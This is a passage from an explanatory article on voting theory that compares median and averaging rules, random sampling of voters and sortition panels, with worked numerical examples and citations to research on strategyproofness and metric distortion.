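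When few people have peaks near the median, the population's loss shrinks at a rate between 1/k and 1/√k. In the town where preferred temperatures range from 17 to 25 °C and the density grows with the square of the distance from 21, the outcome with 101 voters typically misses the median by 1.8 °C. But the average distance between people's peaks and the outcome only rises from 3 °C to about 3.04, because the town is almost evenly split at every temperature near 21. In general, if the difference between F and 1/2 grows like the distance from the median raised to the power α, the loss shrinks like k^(−(1 + 1/α)/2). That is 1/k for an ordinary population with α = 1, k^(−2/3) for this town with α = 3, and close to 1/√k when α is very large.

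### A bound that doesn't depend on distance

Anagnostides and colleagues reach the 1/√k rate with a different proof, which also gives a guarantee for a single draw. The proof starts from their lemma about the share e of people whose peaks lie between an outcome and the median. The outcome's social cost is at most 1 + 4e/(1 − 2e) times the minimum, however far the outcome is from the median.

With 1,001 sampled voters, the percentile error is at most about 3.1 points in 95% of draws. By the lemma, the total distance from the population's peaks to the outcome in those draws is at most 13% above the minimum, whatever the distribution of peaks.

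Averaged over all draws, the share of the population between the two medians is about 0.4/√k, so the extra cost is at most about 1.6/√k. This is the idea behind the sampling theorem of Anagnostides and colleagues, that a sample of order 1/ε² has an expected cost ratio of at most 1 + ε as the population grows. But the lemma overstates the average loss almost fivefold, because it assumes the worst population for each possible draw separately, while a real town has only one distribution of peaks. If 55% of the peaks are at one point and 45% at another, an error of four percentile points adds no cost, and an error of six toward the smaller group adds the same cost as an error of ten.

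The theorem also covers decisions about several quantities at once, such as a library's budget and its opening hours. If a person's loss is the sum of the distances on each quantity and the sample takes a separate median for each, the ratio is at most 1 + ε on every quantity, and therefore on the total. The sample doesn't need to grow with the number of quantities. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the lemma fails on a tree, such as a road network with branches.

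In a general metric space, where points need not lie on a line, the panel size needed depends on the number of options. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, suppose that a panel picks the option with the smallest total distance from its own members. In their worst example, one option is just over 3 from everybody, and each possible panel also has an option that is 3 from its members and 9 from everyone else. Every panel picks its own option, and for a small panel that option's total distance from the population is almost three times the minimum. No such set of options exists on a line. They show that, with m options, a random panel of order ln(m/ε)/ε² members is enough to bring the total distance within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, and that no method of choosing panels can do much better. On a line, the panel size needs no logarithmic factor, even when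 every point is an option.

### Squared distance as a measure of loss

Cohensius and colleagues measure the loss by the expected squared distance from the population's median. In an ordinary population, this is the excess cost divided by f(m), so both measures rank two rules the same way within one town, at least for large samples. But the choice of measure can change how much sampling appears to matter in one town compared with another. Among the four towns with a median of 21 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, the uniform town has six times the expected squared error of the double exponential town, but only about 2.4 times the excess cost.

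Without a density at the median, the expected squared distance from the median can be large even when the expected excess cost is tiny. Suppose 51% of a town want the pool to open at noon and 49% want it to open at 8. A sample of 101 chooses 8 o'clock in 42% of draws. The expected squared distance from noon is 0.42 × 16, or 6.7 square hours. The expected excess cost is 0.42 × 0.02 × 4 hours, or two minutes per person. As the split gets closer to even, the squared distance approaches 8 square hours however many people vote, while the excess cost falls to zero. Excess cost is therefore the better measure of how much people lose. Squared distance suits a planner who cares about matching the population median itself, for example because a different result would look like a mistake.

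### How many voters are enough?

The table gives the expected extra cost over the minimum for samples of different sizes.

| Voters drawn | Uniform population | Normal population | Worst case | Smaller camp in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 41% | 100% | close to 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 32% | 23% |
| 11 | 7.7% | 6.6% | 13% | 37% |
| 101 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% | 46% |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 49% |

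To keep the loss to 1%, a sample needs 99 voters if the population is uniform, about 80 if it is normal, and about 1,200 in the worst case. To keep it to 5%, 57 voters are enough for any population. So a sample of around 100 is a reasonable default for a budget or a tax rate, where people's peaks are likely to be spread out, and the loss would be less than 4% even if they weren't.

In 1972, the economists Dennis Mueller, Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett proposed a much larger body in "Representative Democracy via Random Selection", a national legislature drawn at random from the voters. Cohensius and colleagues report that the three economists thought it would need over 1,000 members to work well. Meir and colleagues point out that ancient Athens had 1,100 magistrates, 1,000 of them chosen by lot. On the line, a body of 1,000 limits the average loss to about 1% in every population, so it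 is a good size for a legislature that must decide many questions with unknown distributions of opinion. In an ordinary population, 100 members are enough to limit the loss to 1%.

Mueller, Tollison and Willett cared more about other effects of random selection than about accuracy on a line. In the passage reprinted in Equality by Lot's *Mueller, Tollison and Willett advocating sortition in 1972* (2023), they argue that a random legislature would represent minorities in proportion to their numbers and remove the incentive to win votes with local spending projects. They also expected it to differ from a parliament of "median position representatives". Its members would be more varied, but if their preferences on a question were single-peaked, the outcome of their vote would still be the median of their peaks. A small minority would have its share of the seats but would rarely change the result.

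The averages in the table treat a 1% chance of doubling the cost as no worse than a certain loss of 1%. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *Beyond Expected Profit*, study a seller who cares more about bad outcomes and judges a rule by its average loss in the unluckiest fraction of cases, counting luck in both the sample and later demand. The best achievable worst-case excess then shrinks like k^(−1/4) instead of k^(−1/2), so halving it takes sixteen times as many observations instead of four. Ordering a sample quantile doesn't achieve even this slower rate. For one two-point distribution of demand, the seller places either a low order or a high one depending on the sample, and the probability of each approaches one half as the sample grows. The two orders are equally good once made, but the random choice between them adds a risk that never goes away.

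Besbes and Rieger fix this by averaging a window of observations around the chosen rank, with a width of order k^(3/4). This would create a problem in voting, because members could shift the average by misreporting their peaks. The numbers also don't carry over directly, since the seller's loss is lost profit, not distance from a peak. The sample rule performs better for average costs. *Regret Optimality of Sample Average Approximation for Data-Driven Newsvendor Problems* (Lyu, 2024) extends the analysis from linear to more general convex costs and shows that choosing whatever would have been best for the sample still achieves the best possible rate.

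### When each answer has a cost

A bigger sample also takes up more people's time. Meir and colleagues add a cost c for each question put to each voter, measured in the same units as the social cost, and look for the panel size that minimises the total in the worst case. Suppose n people are in two camps one unit apart. The largest possible expected excess is about 0.17/√k per person, so the total to minimise is

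0.17n/√k + ck.

A larger k lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives k = (0.085n/c)^(2/3), so the best panel size grows as the population to the power 2/3. If c = 1, asking one person is as bad as leaving one person a whole unit from their peak. The best panel is then about 90 people for a town of 10,000 and about 1,900 for a city of a million. The city has 100 times as many people but needs a panel only about 21 times as large. The number of issues doesn't change the best panel size if the panel must answer a separate question on each one, because both terms then grow in proportion to the number of issues.

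If the peaks are instead spread uniformly over one unit, the total is about n/(4k) + ck, and the best panel size is √(n/(4c)). That is 50 people for the town and 500 for the city. The best size grows only with the square root of the population, because the benefit of adding voters shrinks faster. The cost per member, c, is much higher for a panel that spends a weekend hearing evidence. With c = 100, the city's best panel is 50 people if the peaks are uniform and about 90 in the worst case.

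## What if the best outcome is the average peak?

The median has the lowest social cost if each extra degree away from a person's peak adds the same harm. Often, though, each extra degree adds more harm than the last. Femi may hardly notice a room one degree colder than she likes, but find it hard to work at four degrees colder. We can model this simply by counting each person's harm as the square of the distance between the outcome and their peak. The squared cost is the average of this harm over the population.

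In the office, the squared cost is 11.9 at the median, 21 °C, and 10.9 at the average, 22 °C. Moving from 21 to 22 adds 16 units of harm to the four people with peaks at 21 or below and takes 23 away from the other three, with 13 of those going to Grace. If the peaks have average μ and standard deviation σ, then

squared cost of y = σ² + (y − μ)².

The first term is the same for every outcome, so the average peak μ is best, and any other outcome is worse for the population by the square of its distance from μ.

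A second argument for the average doesn't involve harm. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, require that the outcome stay the same when two people's peaks move equally far in opposite directions, as when Ana's rises from 18 to 19 and Grace's falls from 28 to 27. A series of such moves can bring all seven peaks to 22. A rule that always adopts a unanimous peak must then choose 22, so it must also choose 22 for the original peaks. The median instead meets the condition that adding one voter at each end of the line leaves the outcome unchanged. No rule that respects unanimity meets both conditions. The condition for the average requires that distances along the line be meaningful, whereas the one for the median requires only an order.

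### An error that more voters do not remove

As a sample grows, its median approaches the population median, m. If m differs from the average peak, μ, the squared error approaches (m − μ)² instead of zero. Suppose residents' preferred library grants in a large town follow an exponential distribution with an average of £40,000, so many people want a small grant and a few want a very large one. The median is about £27,700. The table gives the expected squared error.

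| Voters drawn | Sample average | Sample median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 9.1% | 16.4% |
| 101 | 1.0% | 10.1% |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Everyone | 0% | 9.4% |

Sampling more than a hundred voters barely improves the median's result. If harm is proportional to distance instead, the average is no longer the best outcome, and choosing it causes 6% more total harm than choosing the median.

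The gap between the average and the median is never more than one standard deviation. The proof takes three steps.

1. The gap is at most the average distance between the peaks and m, because μ − m is the average of the signed differences, some of which cancel.
2. That average distance is at most the average distance between the peaks and μ, because the median minimises average distance.
3. The average distance from μ is at most σ, because the average of some numbers is never more than the square root of their average square.

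So the population median has at most twice the lowest possible squared cost. Two camps of nearly equal size come close to this limit. If 51% of a town want the pool to open at noon and 49% want it to open at 8, the average is about 10:02, the standard deviation is about two hours, and the median, noon, is 1.96 hours from the average. Opening at noon has 1.96 times the squared cost of opening at 10:02.

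### Average against median in a symmetric population

In a symmetric population the average and the median coincide, so only the random error matters. The variance of a sample average is σ²/k whatever the population's shape, while Laplace's formula for the sample median depends on f(m), the density at the median. For the four towns with a median of 21 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, a sample of 101 gives these errors.

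| Distribution of peaks | Standard deviation of the sample average | Standard deviation of the sample median | Median's squared error divided by the average's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.20 °C | 0.34 °C | 3 |
| Normal | 0.20 °C | 0.25 °C | 1.57 |
| Logistic | 0.20 °C | 0.22 °C | 1.22 |
| Double exponential | 0.20 °C | 0.14 °C | 0.5 |

In the normal town the ratio is π/2, so the median's squared error is about 57% larger than the average's. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, consider this a small loss of accuracy in exchange for a rule that voters can't manipulate. The median has the smaller error when f(m)·σ is more than one half, which happens when the distribution is sharply concentrated in the middle and has heavy tails, because remote peaks affect the median less. With a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are extremely heavy, the average of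 a thousand peaks varies as much as a single voter's peak.

### What happens when everyone exaggerates

These comparisons assume that people report their peaks honestly, but averaging gives them a reason to exaggerate. To see how far they would go, suppose three households must decide what share of a fund goes to a playground, with the rest going to the library. Their peaks are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Each household names a share from 0 to 1, and the group adopts the average. If all three report honestly, the average is 0.43.

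1. The first household wants less, so it reports 0, and the average falls to 0.4.
2. The second also wants less. It reports 0 too, which brings the average to 0.3, its peak.
3. The third household wants more and reports 1, so the average rises to 1/3.
4. The first two households would still like a lower share but can't report less than 0, and the third can't report more than 1.

The reports 0, 0 and 1 are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no voter can gain by changing their own report alone. No other outcome is possible in equilibrium. In any equilibrium, everyone with a peak above the outcome must report 1, and everyone with a peak below it must report 0. An outcome between 0.1 and 0.3 would require reports of 0, 1 and 1, which average 2/3. An outcome of exactly 0.3 would require the second household to report −0.1, which is not allowed. The remaining cases fail for similar reasons.

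The outcome, 1/3, is also the median of the three true peaks and two phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3. If the second household's peak were 0.4, it would report 0.2 and get 0.4, which is again the median of the five numbers.

Renault and Trannoy (2003) prove this in general in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*. With n voters of equal weight and any single-peaked preferences, averaging has exactly one equilibrium outcome, the median of the n peaks and n − 1 phantoms at 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n. Burkov's school had found these same evenly spaced phantoms. That median is strategyproof, so the group can ask voters for their true peaks and add the phantoms itself. If the voters have unequal weights, the phantoms are running totals of the weights, counted from the highest peak down, so they depend on the order of the peaks.

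Under the rule with evenly spread phantoms, the outcome is above a cut point t exactly when more than a share t of the voters have peaks above t. Under the plain median, the share needed is one half at every t. If 20% of a town want the whole fund spent on Catholic schools and 80% want all of it spent on public ones, the median gives the Catholic schools nothing and averaging gives them 20%. Renault and Trannoy recommend averaging as a way to protect minorities.

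Some tax systems already average individual choices, weighted by tax paid. Ontario households choose which school board receives their property tax, and French firms choose which institutions receive their training tax. Renault and Trannoy report that firms, especially small ones, typically give the whole training tax to one institution, although they could divide it. This matches the equilibrium, though firms might also do it to save paperwork. Spain and Italy cap the share that a taxpayer may direct to the church, which limits how far a determined minority can move the result.

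In *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules*, Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013) extend the result to a wider class of rules. These rules take the average report and apply an increasing transformation to it (Nunez and Xefteris, *Implementation via approval mechanisms*). An equilibrium is a useful prediction only if voters can find it, and Yamamura and Kawasaki also prove that voters who keep switching to their best responses reach one from any starting point.

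### How far the equilibrium is from the true average

In a large population, the equilibrium outcome y is the point where the share of people with peaks above y equals y. So a share y of the peaks lie between y and 1, and the rest lie between 0 and y. The average peak is therefore at least y·y and at most y·1 + (1 − y)·y. Both limits are y(1 − y) away from y, so the outcome differs from the average peak by at most y(1 − y), which is never more than 1/4.

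Renault and Trannoy's 2011 article derives equivalent limits. If the true average is 1/2, the equilibrium lies between 0.29 and 0.71, while the median could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The article gives 0.21 as the largest possible error, but that figure holds only for a true average of 1/2. For example, if half the population want 0 and the other half want 1/2, the average is 1/4 and the equilibrium outcome is 1/2, an error of 0.25.

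Averaging the votes does not always bring the outcome closer to the average peak than taking the median does. In another of their examples, 60% of the peaks are uniform between 0 and 0.4 and the other 40% are at 0.4. The average peak is 0.28, the median is 0.33, and the equilibrium under averaging is 0.4. The equilibrium is that high because people who want 0.4 can exaggerate all the way to 1, while people who want 0.1 can go down only to 0.

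### Do people exaggerate in experiments?

Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, tested three rules on 135 students in Cyprus. In each of about 80 rounds, groups of five chose a number from 1 to 100. Each student had a peak that the whole group could see, and lost one point for every unit between the outcome and that peak. A third of the students used the average, a third used the median, and a third used the "Olympic" average, which drops the highest and lowest reports.

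In theory, dropping extreme reports doesn't stop voters from exaggerating. If all five report 0 or 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the Olympic average, which drops the highest and lowest reports, is 0 if at most one person reports 1, 1/3 if two do, 2/3 if three do, and 1 if four or five do. These numbers act as the phantoms. Louis and colleagues prove that voters still go to the extremes unless the rule drops everything except the middle report. They use a stricter equilibrium, in which no group of voters can gain by changing their reports together, because under a trimmed average any outcome can be an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

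| Rule | Phantoms for five voters | Average distance from the predicted equilibrium | Average distance from the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| Olympic average | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Median | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2.3 | 11.2 |

Under the two averaging rules, most reports were at one end of the scale. The outcomes behaved like a mixture weighted 77% on the equilibrium and 23% on the result of honest voting. Averaging landed closer to the true average than the median did, but only by about three points out of 100. Louis and colleagues had also picked peaks for which the rules should differ, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary groups. Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023) find in the published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, that trimming raises efficiency, measured by the average payoff. That fits the payoffs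 they used, since the median minimises total distance.

Other experiments also find exaggeration, though less uniformly. Marchese and Montefiori (2011) reported the first of these in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*. Renault and Trannoy read its results as showing no strong misreporting, with outcomes between the honest and strategic predictions. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, cite the same study as evidence that people vote for the extremes when the best strategy is easy to see.

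In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, 120 students divided a budget among three projects, so the possible outcomes did not lie on a line. One rule averaged the proposals. The other took the median for each project and rescaled the three medians to fit the budget. About 6% of reports were honest under averaging, against 19% under the median rule. When the students did not know each other's peaks, honest reports under averaging fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. The median rule gave higher average payoffs, 39 against 33 per round. However, a student's payoff dropped steeply near the peak and then levelled off, whereas squared harm rises slowly near the peak and then faster. The experiment therefore doesn't show which rule would do better under squared harm.

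### The best strategyproof estimate of the average

A group that wants the average peak without giving voters a reason to exaggerate can look for the strategyproof rule that comes closest to it. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah study this problem. They draw n peaks at random from an unknown population and measure a rule by the expected squared distance between its outcome and the population's average peak. By Moulin's theorem, if the rule must also be anonymous and efficient, they only have to choose where to put n − 1 phantoms.

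Caragiannis and colleagues begin with symmetric populations. With an odd sample, the plain median is at least as accurate as the peak at any other fixed rank. With an even sample, they call the lower and upper middle peaks the left and right medians. They prove that placing one phantom anywhere on the line, and splitting the other n − 2 equally between the two ends, does at least as well as either median, and strictly better if the density is positive everywhere. The outcome is then that one phantom's position if it falls between the two medians, and otherwise the median nearer to it.

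The proof compares the rules' outcomes on each sample. If the phantom is at or below the population's centre, the new rule differs from the left median only when the left median is below the phantom. The rule then moves the outcome up towards the phantom and never past it, so the outcome gets closer to the centre. If the phantom is above the centre, the same argument applies to the right median. By symmetry the left and right medians have the same expected squared error, so the new rule beats both.

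With two voters and peaks uniform from 0 to 1, the left median has an expected squared error of 0.083, the same as a single voter. Adding a phantom at 0.25 lowers the error to 0.048, and placing it at 0.5 instead lowers it to 0.021. The improvement shrinks in large samples because the phantom rarely falls between the two middle peaks. Using more phantoms can increase the error. If all n − 1 are at 0, the rule is more accurate than the median when the population's centre is 0, but less accurate when the centre is far from 0.

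Larger gains are possible when the population isn't symmetric and the designer knows the range of possible peaks, say from 0 to 1. Caragiannis and colleagues compare rules by their largest squared error over all populations on that range, as the sample grows without limit. This error is 1/4 for the median and 1/16 for the best strategyproof rules, including the one with evenly spread phantoms.

A population with peaks only at 0 and 1 shows why. Let p be the share of voters at 1, which is also the average peak. The sample median is always 0 or 1, so when p is 1/2 it misses the average by 1/2, a squared error of 1/4. With evenly spread phantoms, the outcome is above t when more than a share t of the sample has peaks above t. Here the share with peaks above t is the same for every t between 0 and 1, so the outcome equals that share, which is the sample average. For a sample of 101 voters and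 p = 1/2, the expected squared error is about 0.0025. Caragiannis and colleagues show that, in the limit, only evenly spread phantoms give the average for every p.

Populations with peaks between 0 and 1 are harder, and no strategyproof rule can bring the worst-case squared error below 1/16. Let g be the share of phantoms at or below 1/2. In one population, a share g of the people have their peaks at 1/2 and the rest at 0. In another, a share g have theirs at 1 and the rest at 1/2. After tiny adjustments to break ties, the rule chooses 1/2 in both. The average peaks are g/2 and (1 + g)/2, so the errors are (1 − g)/2 and g/2. Whatever g is, one of these errors is at least 1/4, so its square is at least 1/16.

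Evenly spread phantoms keep the error within 1/4 for every population, as the argument about y(1 − y) showed. Other placements do equally well in the worst case. For example, the designer could move every phantom below 1/4 to 0 and every phantom above 3/4 to 1.

If everyone reported honestly, a large enough sample could bring the error as close to zero as we wanted. Caragiannis and colleagues cite a 1950 result of Hodges and Lehmann that averaging the n reports with √n extra reports at 1/2 gives the lowest worst-case error. With 100 voters, the expected squared error of this method is at most about 0.002. The lower limit of 1/16 is about thirty times as large, and more voters don't reduce it.

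The worst case may not be typical. Caragiannis and colleagues also compared the two rules for populations whose peaks follow a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1. Evenly spread phantoms did better for most combinations of average and standard deviation, particularly when the peaks were widely spread. When people mostly agree, the phantoms pull the outcome towards the middle of the scale. For example, if the peaks are normal around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the rule with phantoms chooses about 0.24, while the median equals the average of 0.2.

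The result also depends on where the scale ends. Suppose the parish council allows grants from £0 to £100,000 and uses four evenly spread phantoms, at £20,000, £40,000, £60,000 and £80,000. The grant is £40,000, close to the average peak of £44,000. If the council raises the limit to £200,000, the phantoms move to £40,000, £80,000, £120,000 and £160,000, and the grant rises to £60,000, although nobody's peak has changed.

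## What changes when only a few fixed options can be chosen?

Most votes offer a short list, such as three candidates or two versions of a bill, and the median may not be on it. If everyone prefers whichever option is nearer their peak, their preferences over the listed options are still single-peaked. So the median voter's favourite, the listed option nearest the median, beats every other option. But it may not have the lowest social cost. For example, if the parish council must choose between grants of £15,000 and £47,000, the lower one wins although its social cost is higher.

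Social cost falls up to the median and rises after it, so the best listed option is always one of the two on either side of the median. The vote picks whichever of these is nearer the median, even if the other has a lower social cost. For the council, the winner's cost is only 5% higher than the best option's, but in other cases it can be three times as high.

### A winner that costs three times as much

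A town must give an entire fund to either the library (0) or the playground (1). Of its residents, 51% want the playground to get 0.49 of the fund, and the other 49% want it to get everything. The first group slightly prefers 0 to 1, so 0 wins.

| Outcome | Distance for the 51% | Distance for the 49% | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.26 |

The total distance from voters to the winner is 2.8 times the total distance to the loser. This ratio approaches 3 as the groups become equal in size and the first group's peak approaches 1/2, but it can't exceed 3. Suppose a share x of the population prefers option W to option O, and the options are a distance D apart.

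1. Everyone who prefers W is at least D/2 from O, so the social cost of O is at least xD/2.
2. Choosing W instead of O harms only the other 1 − x, and each of them loses at most D.
3. The social cost of W is therefore at most 1 + 2(1 − x)/x times that of O, which simplifies to 2/x − 1.

Here and below, the cost ratio compares an outcome with O, the best option on the list, rather than with the best point on the line. If at least half the population prefers the winner to O, the winner's cost ratio is at most 3.

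The votes alone don't determine which option has the lower social cost. In a second town, 51% want the playground to get nothing and 49% want it to get 0.51. The votes are the same as in the first town, but now the social cost is 0.25 for option 0 and 0.75 for option 1. A rule that uses only rankings and no randomness must choose the same option in both towns, so its ratio is about 3 in one of them. *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) gives a version of this example with only two voters. A coin toss has a ratio of about 2 in both towns, and as the split approaches 50–50, no other lottery has a lower ratio in both.

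The first town could ask residents for their exact peaks and choose the option with the lowest total distance. But the 51% could then report 0 instead of 0.49, and 0 would win again. Feldman, Fiat and Golomb (2016), in *On Voting and Facility Location*, prove more generally that a deterministic strategyproof rule can't use any information about people's positions beyond their rankings of the options. It follows from the example of the two towns that no such rule can guarantee a ratio below 3, and choosing the median voter's favourite achieves 3.

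Improving the list of options helps more than improving the voting rule. If the town could also split the fund equally, everyone would prefer that to 0, and it would beat 1 with 51% of the vote. Its social cost, 0.25, is lower than that of either original option. In general, if the listed grants are £5,000 apart, the winner is at most £2,500 from the median, so people end up on average at most £2,500 further from their preferred grant than they would with the median.

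### Why a larger sample does not help

When a random sample votes, the option preferred by the sample's median voter wins. A large sample almost always chooses what the whole population would have chosen, even when that is the worse option. In the first town, a single random voter picks the better option 49% of the time, which gives an expected cost ratio of 1.9. With 101 voters, the chance falls to 42% and the ratio rises to 2.1. The ratio is 2.4 with 1,001 voters and 2.8 when everyone votes.

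The bound 2/x − 1 gives the worst case for each sample size. If a share x of the population prefers the worse option, the expected extra cost is at most G(x)·2(1 − x)/x times the minimum, where G(x) is again that option's chance of winning a majority of the sample. With two options, the expected extra cost approaches this limit when the supporters of the worse one are almost at the midpoint and everyone else is at the better one. The limit is the same for more than two options on a line, because the argument applies separately to each gap between neighbouring options.

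| Voters drawn | Worst-case cost ratio | Share who prefer the worse option in that case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | close to 0% |
| 3 | 2.06 | 39% |
| 5 | 2.00 | 48% |
| 11 | 2.04 | 55% |
| 101 | 2.40 | 56% |
| 1,001 | 2.72 | 53% |
| Everyone | 3 | just over 50% |

When any point can be chosen, the worst case improves steadily towards 1 as the sample grows. With a short list of options, the worst case is best at about five voters and then gets worse. A larger sample can still do much better in other cases. If 70% of a town are at one option and 30% are at the other, five voters raise the expected cost by 22% over that of the better option, while 101 voters raise it by almost nothing. The small sample does better in the worst case only because it sometimes picks the minority's option when the majority prefers the costlier one.

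### A lottery with a ratio of 2

Feldman and colleagues designed a lottery, the "spike" mechanism, that gets the same benefit from everybody's votes. Each person names a favourite option, and the organisers arrange the votes along the line and pick one at random. A vote near the middle is four times as likely to be picked as one at either end. If a share p of the voters, no more than half, favour options at one end of the line, the chance of picking one of their votes is

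p/(2(1 − p)).

The two-option case shows where this formula comes from. If the smaller camp's option is the worse one, the extra cost of choosing it is at most 2(1 − p)/p times the minimum. Multiplying this bound by the chance of choosing that option gives exactly 1, so the expected cost is at most twice the minimum. If the larger camp's option is the worse one, the expected extra cost is at most p(2 − 3p)/(1 − p)² times the minimum, and this bound reaches its maximum of 1 when the camps are equal.

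The spike lottery lies between two simpler rules, each with a worst-case ratio of 3. Choosing the median voter's favourite does badly when the camps are nearly equal and the larger one has only a slight preference. Choosing a random voter's favourite does badly when a tiny camp's option is chosen. If 10% of voters favour one end, their option is chosen 10% of the time under the random-voter rule, 5.6% of the time under the spike lottery, and never under the median rule.

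The lottery is strategyproof because the chance of picking each place in the order doesn't depend on the votes. Feldman and colleagues prove that no strategyproof lottery can guarantee a ratio below 2 on a line, even if voters report their exact positions. No lottery that uses only rankings can do so either, even if everyone is honest. A majority vote of five random people comes within 0.01 of this limit.

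### Rankings in any metric space

The proof of the bound 2/x − 1 used only the fact that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so the bound holds in any metric space, such as a road network or a map of political opinions with several dimensions. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) notes that a Condorcet winner has a ratio of at most 3 in any metric space. Away from the line, though, a Condorcet winner may not exist.

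The metric distortion of a rule that sees only rankings is its worst-case cost ratio. In 2020, Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found a rule, plurality matching, that achieves 3 in every metric space. It picks an option for which the voters can be paired so that each likes it at least as much as their partner's first choice. Lotteries can do better. The best known lottery has a ratio of 2.1248, and no lottery can guarantee less than 2.1126, according to *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026). On a line, the spike lottery achieves 2, so the line is slightly easier than the general case.

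These lotteries may give some chance to many candidates, including ones that most voters reject. Seddighin and Seddighin prove that some lottery over only two candidates always has a ratio below 3. The guaranteed improvement is far too small to matter in practice, but it grows when one candidate is popular. If half the voters have the same first choice, some lottery over two candidates has a ratio of at most 7/3.

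Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information*, ask how many random voters must submit rankings to come close to these results. One of their rules is Copeland's, which chooses the option that wins the most two-way votes. Caragiannis and colleagues later reduced the sample needed for a ratio near 3 in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*. For m options, the sample sizes are, up to constant factors:

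| Rule for the panel's rankings | Panel size | Cost ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland's rule | ln(m)/ε² | 5 + ε in 99% of draws | Anagnostides and colleagues |
| Plurality matching | m/ε² | 3 + ε in 99% of draws | Anagnostides and colleagues |
| A rule with a ratio of 3 | ln(m/ε)/ε² | 3 + ε on average | Caragiannis and colleagues |

On a line with an odd panel, Copeland's rule picks the sample median's favourite, so the gap between the first two rows disappears. The number of options doesn't matter. If the sample median is off by 3.1 percentile points, the 95% limit for 1,001 voters, at least 46.9% of the population still prefers the winner to any given rival. With x = 0.469, the bound 2/x − 1 limits the ratio to 3.3.

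### Panels that weigh how much their members care

Caragiannis and colleagues mainly study panels that choose the option with the lowest total distance from their members, as people might after discussing frankly how much each cares. In the town with the fund, a panel of 11 would choose the library only if all 11 members came from the 51%, which happens in fewer than one draw in a thousand. The method depends on members being honest, since they could gain by exaggerating.

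In one example, three options have total distances of 101, 39 and 49 from a group of ten people. A random panel of two picks the worst option in 17 of the 45 possible draws, and the total distance of the panel's choice is on average 1.66 times the smallest total.

The ratio also depends on how the organisers choose the panel. Suppose they appoint a fixed panel before two options appear. The first option is just under 3 from each panel member and just under 5 from everyone else. The second is 3 from each member but only 1 from everyone else. The panel narrowly prefers the first, and if the panel is small, the population's total distance to that option is almost five times its total distance to the second. This example needs a space in which every two people are the same distance apart, which is impossible for three people on a line. With voters on a line, an organiser who knew everybody's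 position could appoint the median voter alone, and the ratio would never exceed 3. An organiser who didn't know the positions could appoint a panel whose members are all far from most of the population, and the ratio could be far higher.

A fair lottery, which gives each of the n residents the same chance k/n of a seat, has an expected ratio of at most 3 − 2k/n in every metric space. The proof compares the panel's choice W with the population's best option O.

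1. The panel's total distance to W is no greater than its total distance to O. So W and O are at most twice as far apart as the panel's average distance to O.
2. The panel as a whole loses nothing from W, and each of the n − k outsiders loses at most the distance between W and O.
3. Averaged over a fair lottery, the panel's average distance to O equals the population's, which is the minimum cost. The expected extra cost is therefore at most 2(n − k)/n times the minimum.

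Giving everyone an equal chance of a seat doesn't by itself make large panels accurate. Suppose half a town is at 0 and half at 1, the options are just above −1 and at 1, and the lottery seats one entire half or the other with equal probability. A panel from the half at 0 chooses the option near −1, and a panel from the half at 1 chooses the option at 1, so the expected ratio is almost 2.

Drawing members independently of one another's positions avoids this. If every possible panel of k people is equally likely, the size given earlier, of order ln(m/ε)/ε², is enough for an expected ratio of 1 + ε. The chance that a panel prefers a given bad option to the best one shrinks exponentially with k, and adding these chances over m options produces the logarithm. The constants in the proof are larger than necessary. For two options and a 1% loss, the proof requires about 1.3 million members. But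 for large panels, the worst case with two options is a population in which everyone is located at one of the options, so about 1,200 members are enough, as when any point can be chosen.

*The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) removes the number of options from the formula, showing that a panel of order t·ln(1/ε)/ε² is enough in a space of dimension t, whatever the list of options. The proof has to check only a coarse grid of options, because options close together have nearly the same social cost and distant ones hardly ever win. A line has t = 1, so a panel of order ln(1/ε)/ε² is enough whether the ballot lists three grants or three thousand.

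Frank discussion may be difficult in large panels. Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025), in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, cite psychological research finding that people start to conform in groups of around five. They propose many small random groups that each compare two options, with Copeland's rule combining the results. In the town with the fund, a group of three prefers the library only if all three members come from the 51%. That happens in 13% of groups, so the playground wins easily, although most individuals would vote against it. In any metric space, groups of three guarantee a ratio of at most 2.78, and for groups of k the ratio's excess over 1 shrinks like 1/k. If each group instead chooses at random, with probabilities that reflect how strongly its members feel, groups of four guarantee a ratio of at most 1.91.

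### The risk of a rare, very bad draw

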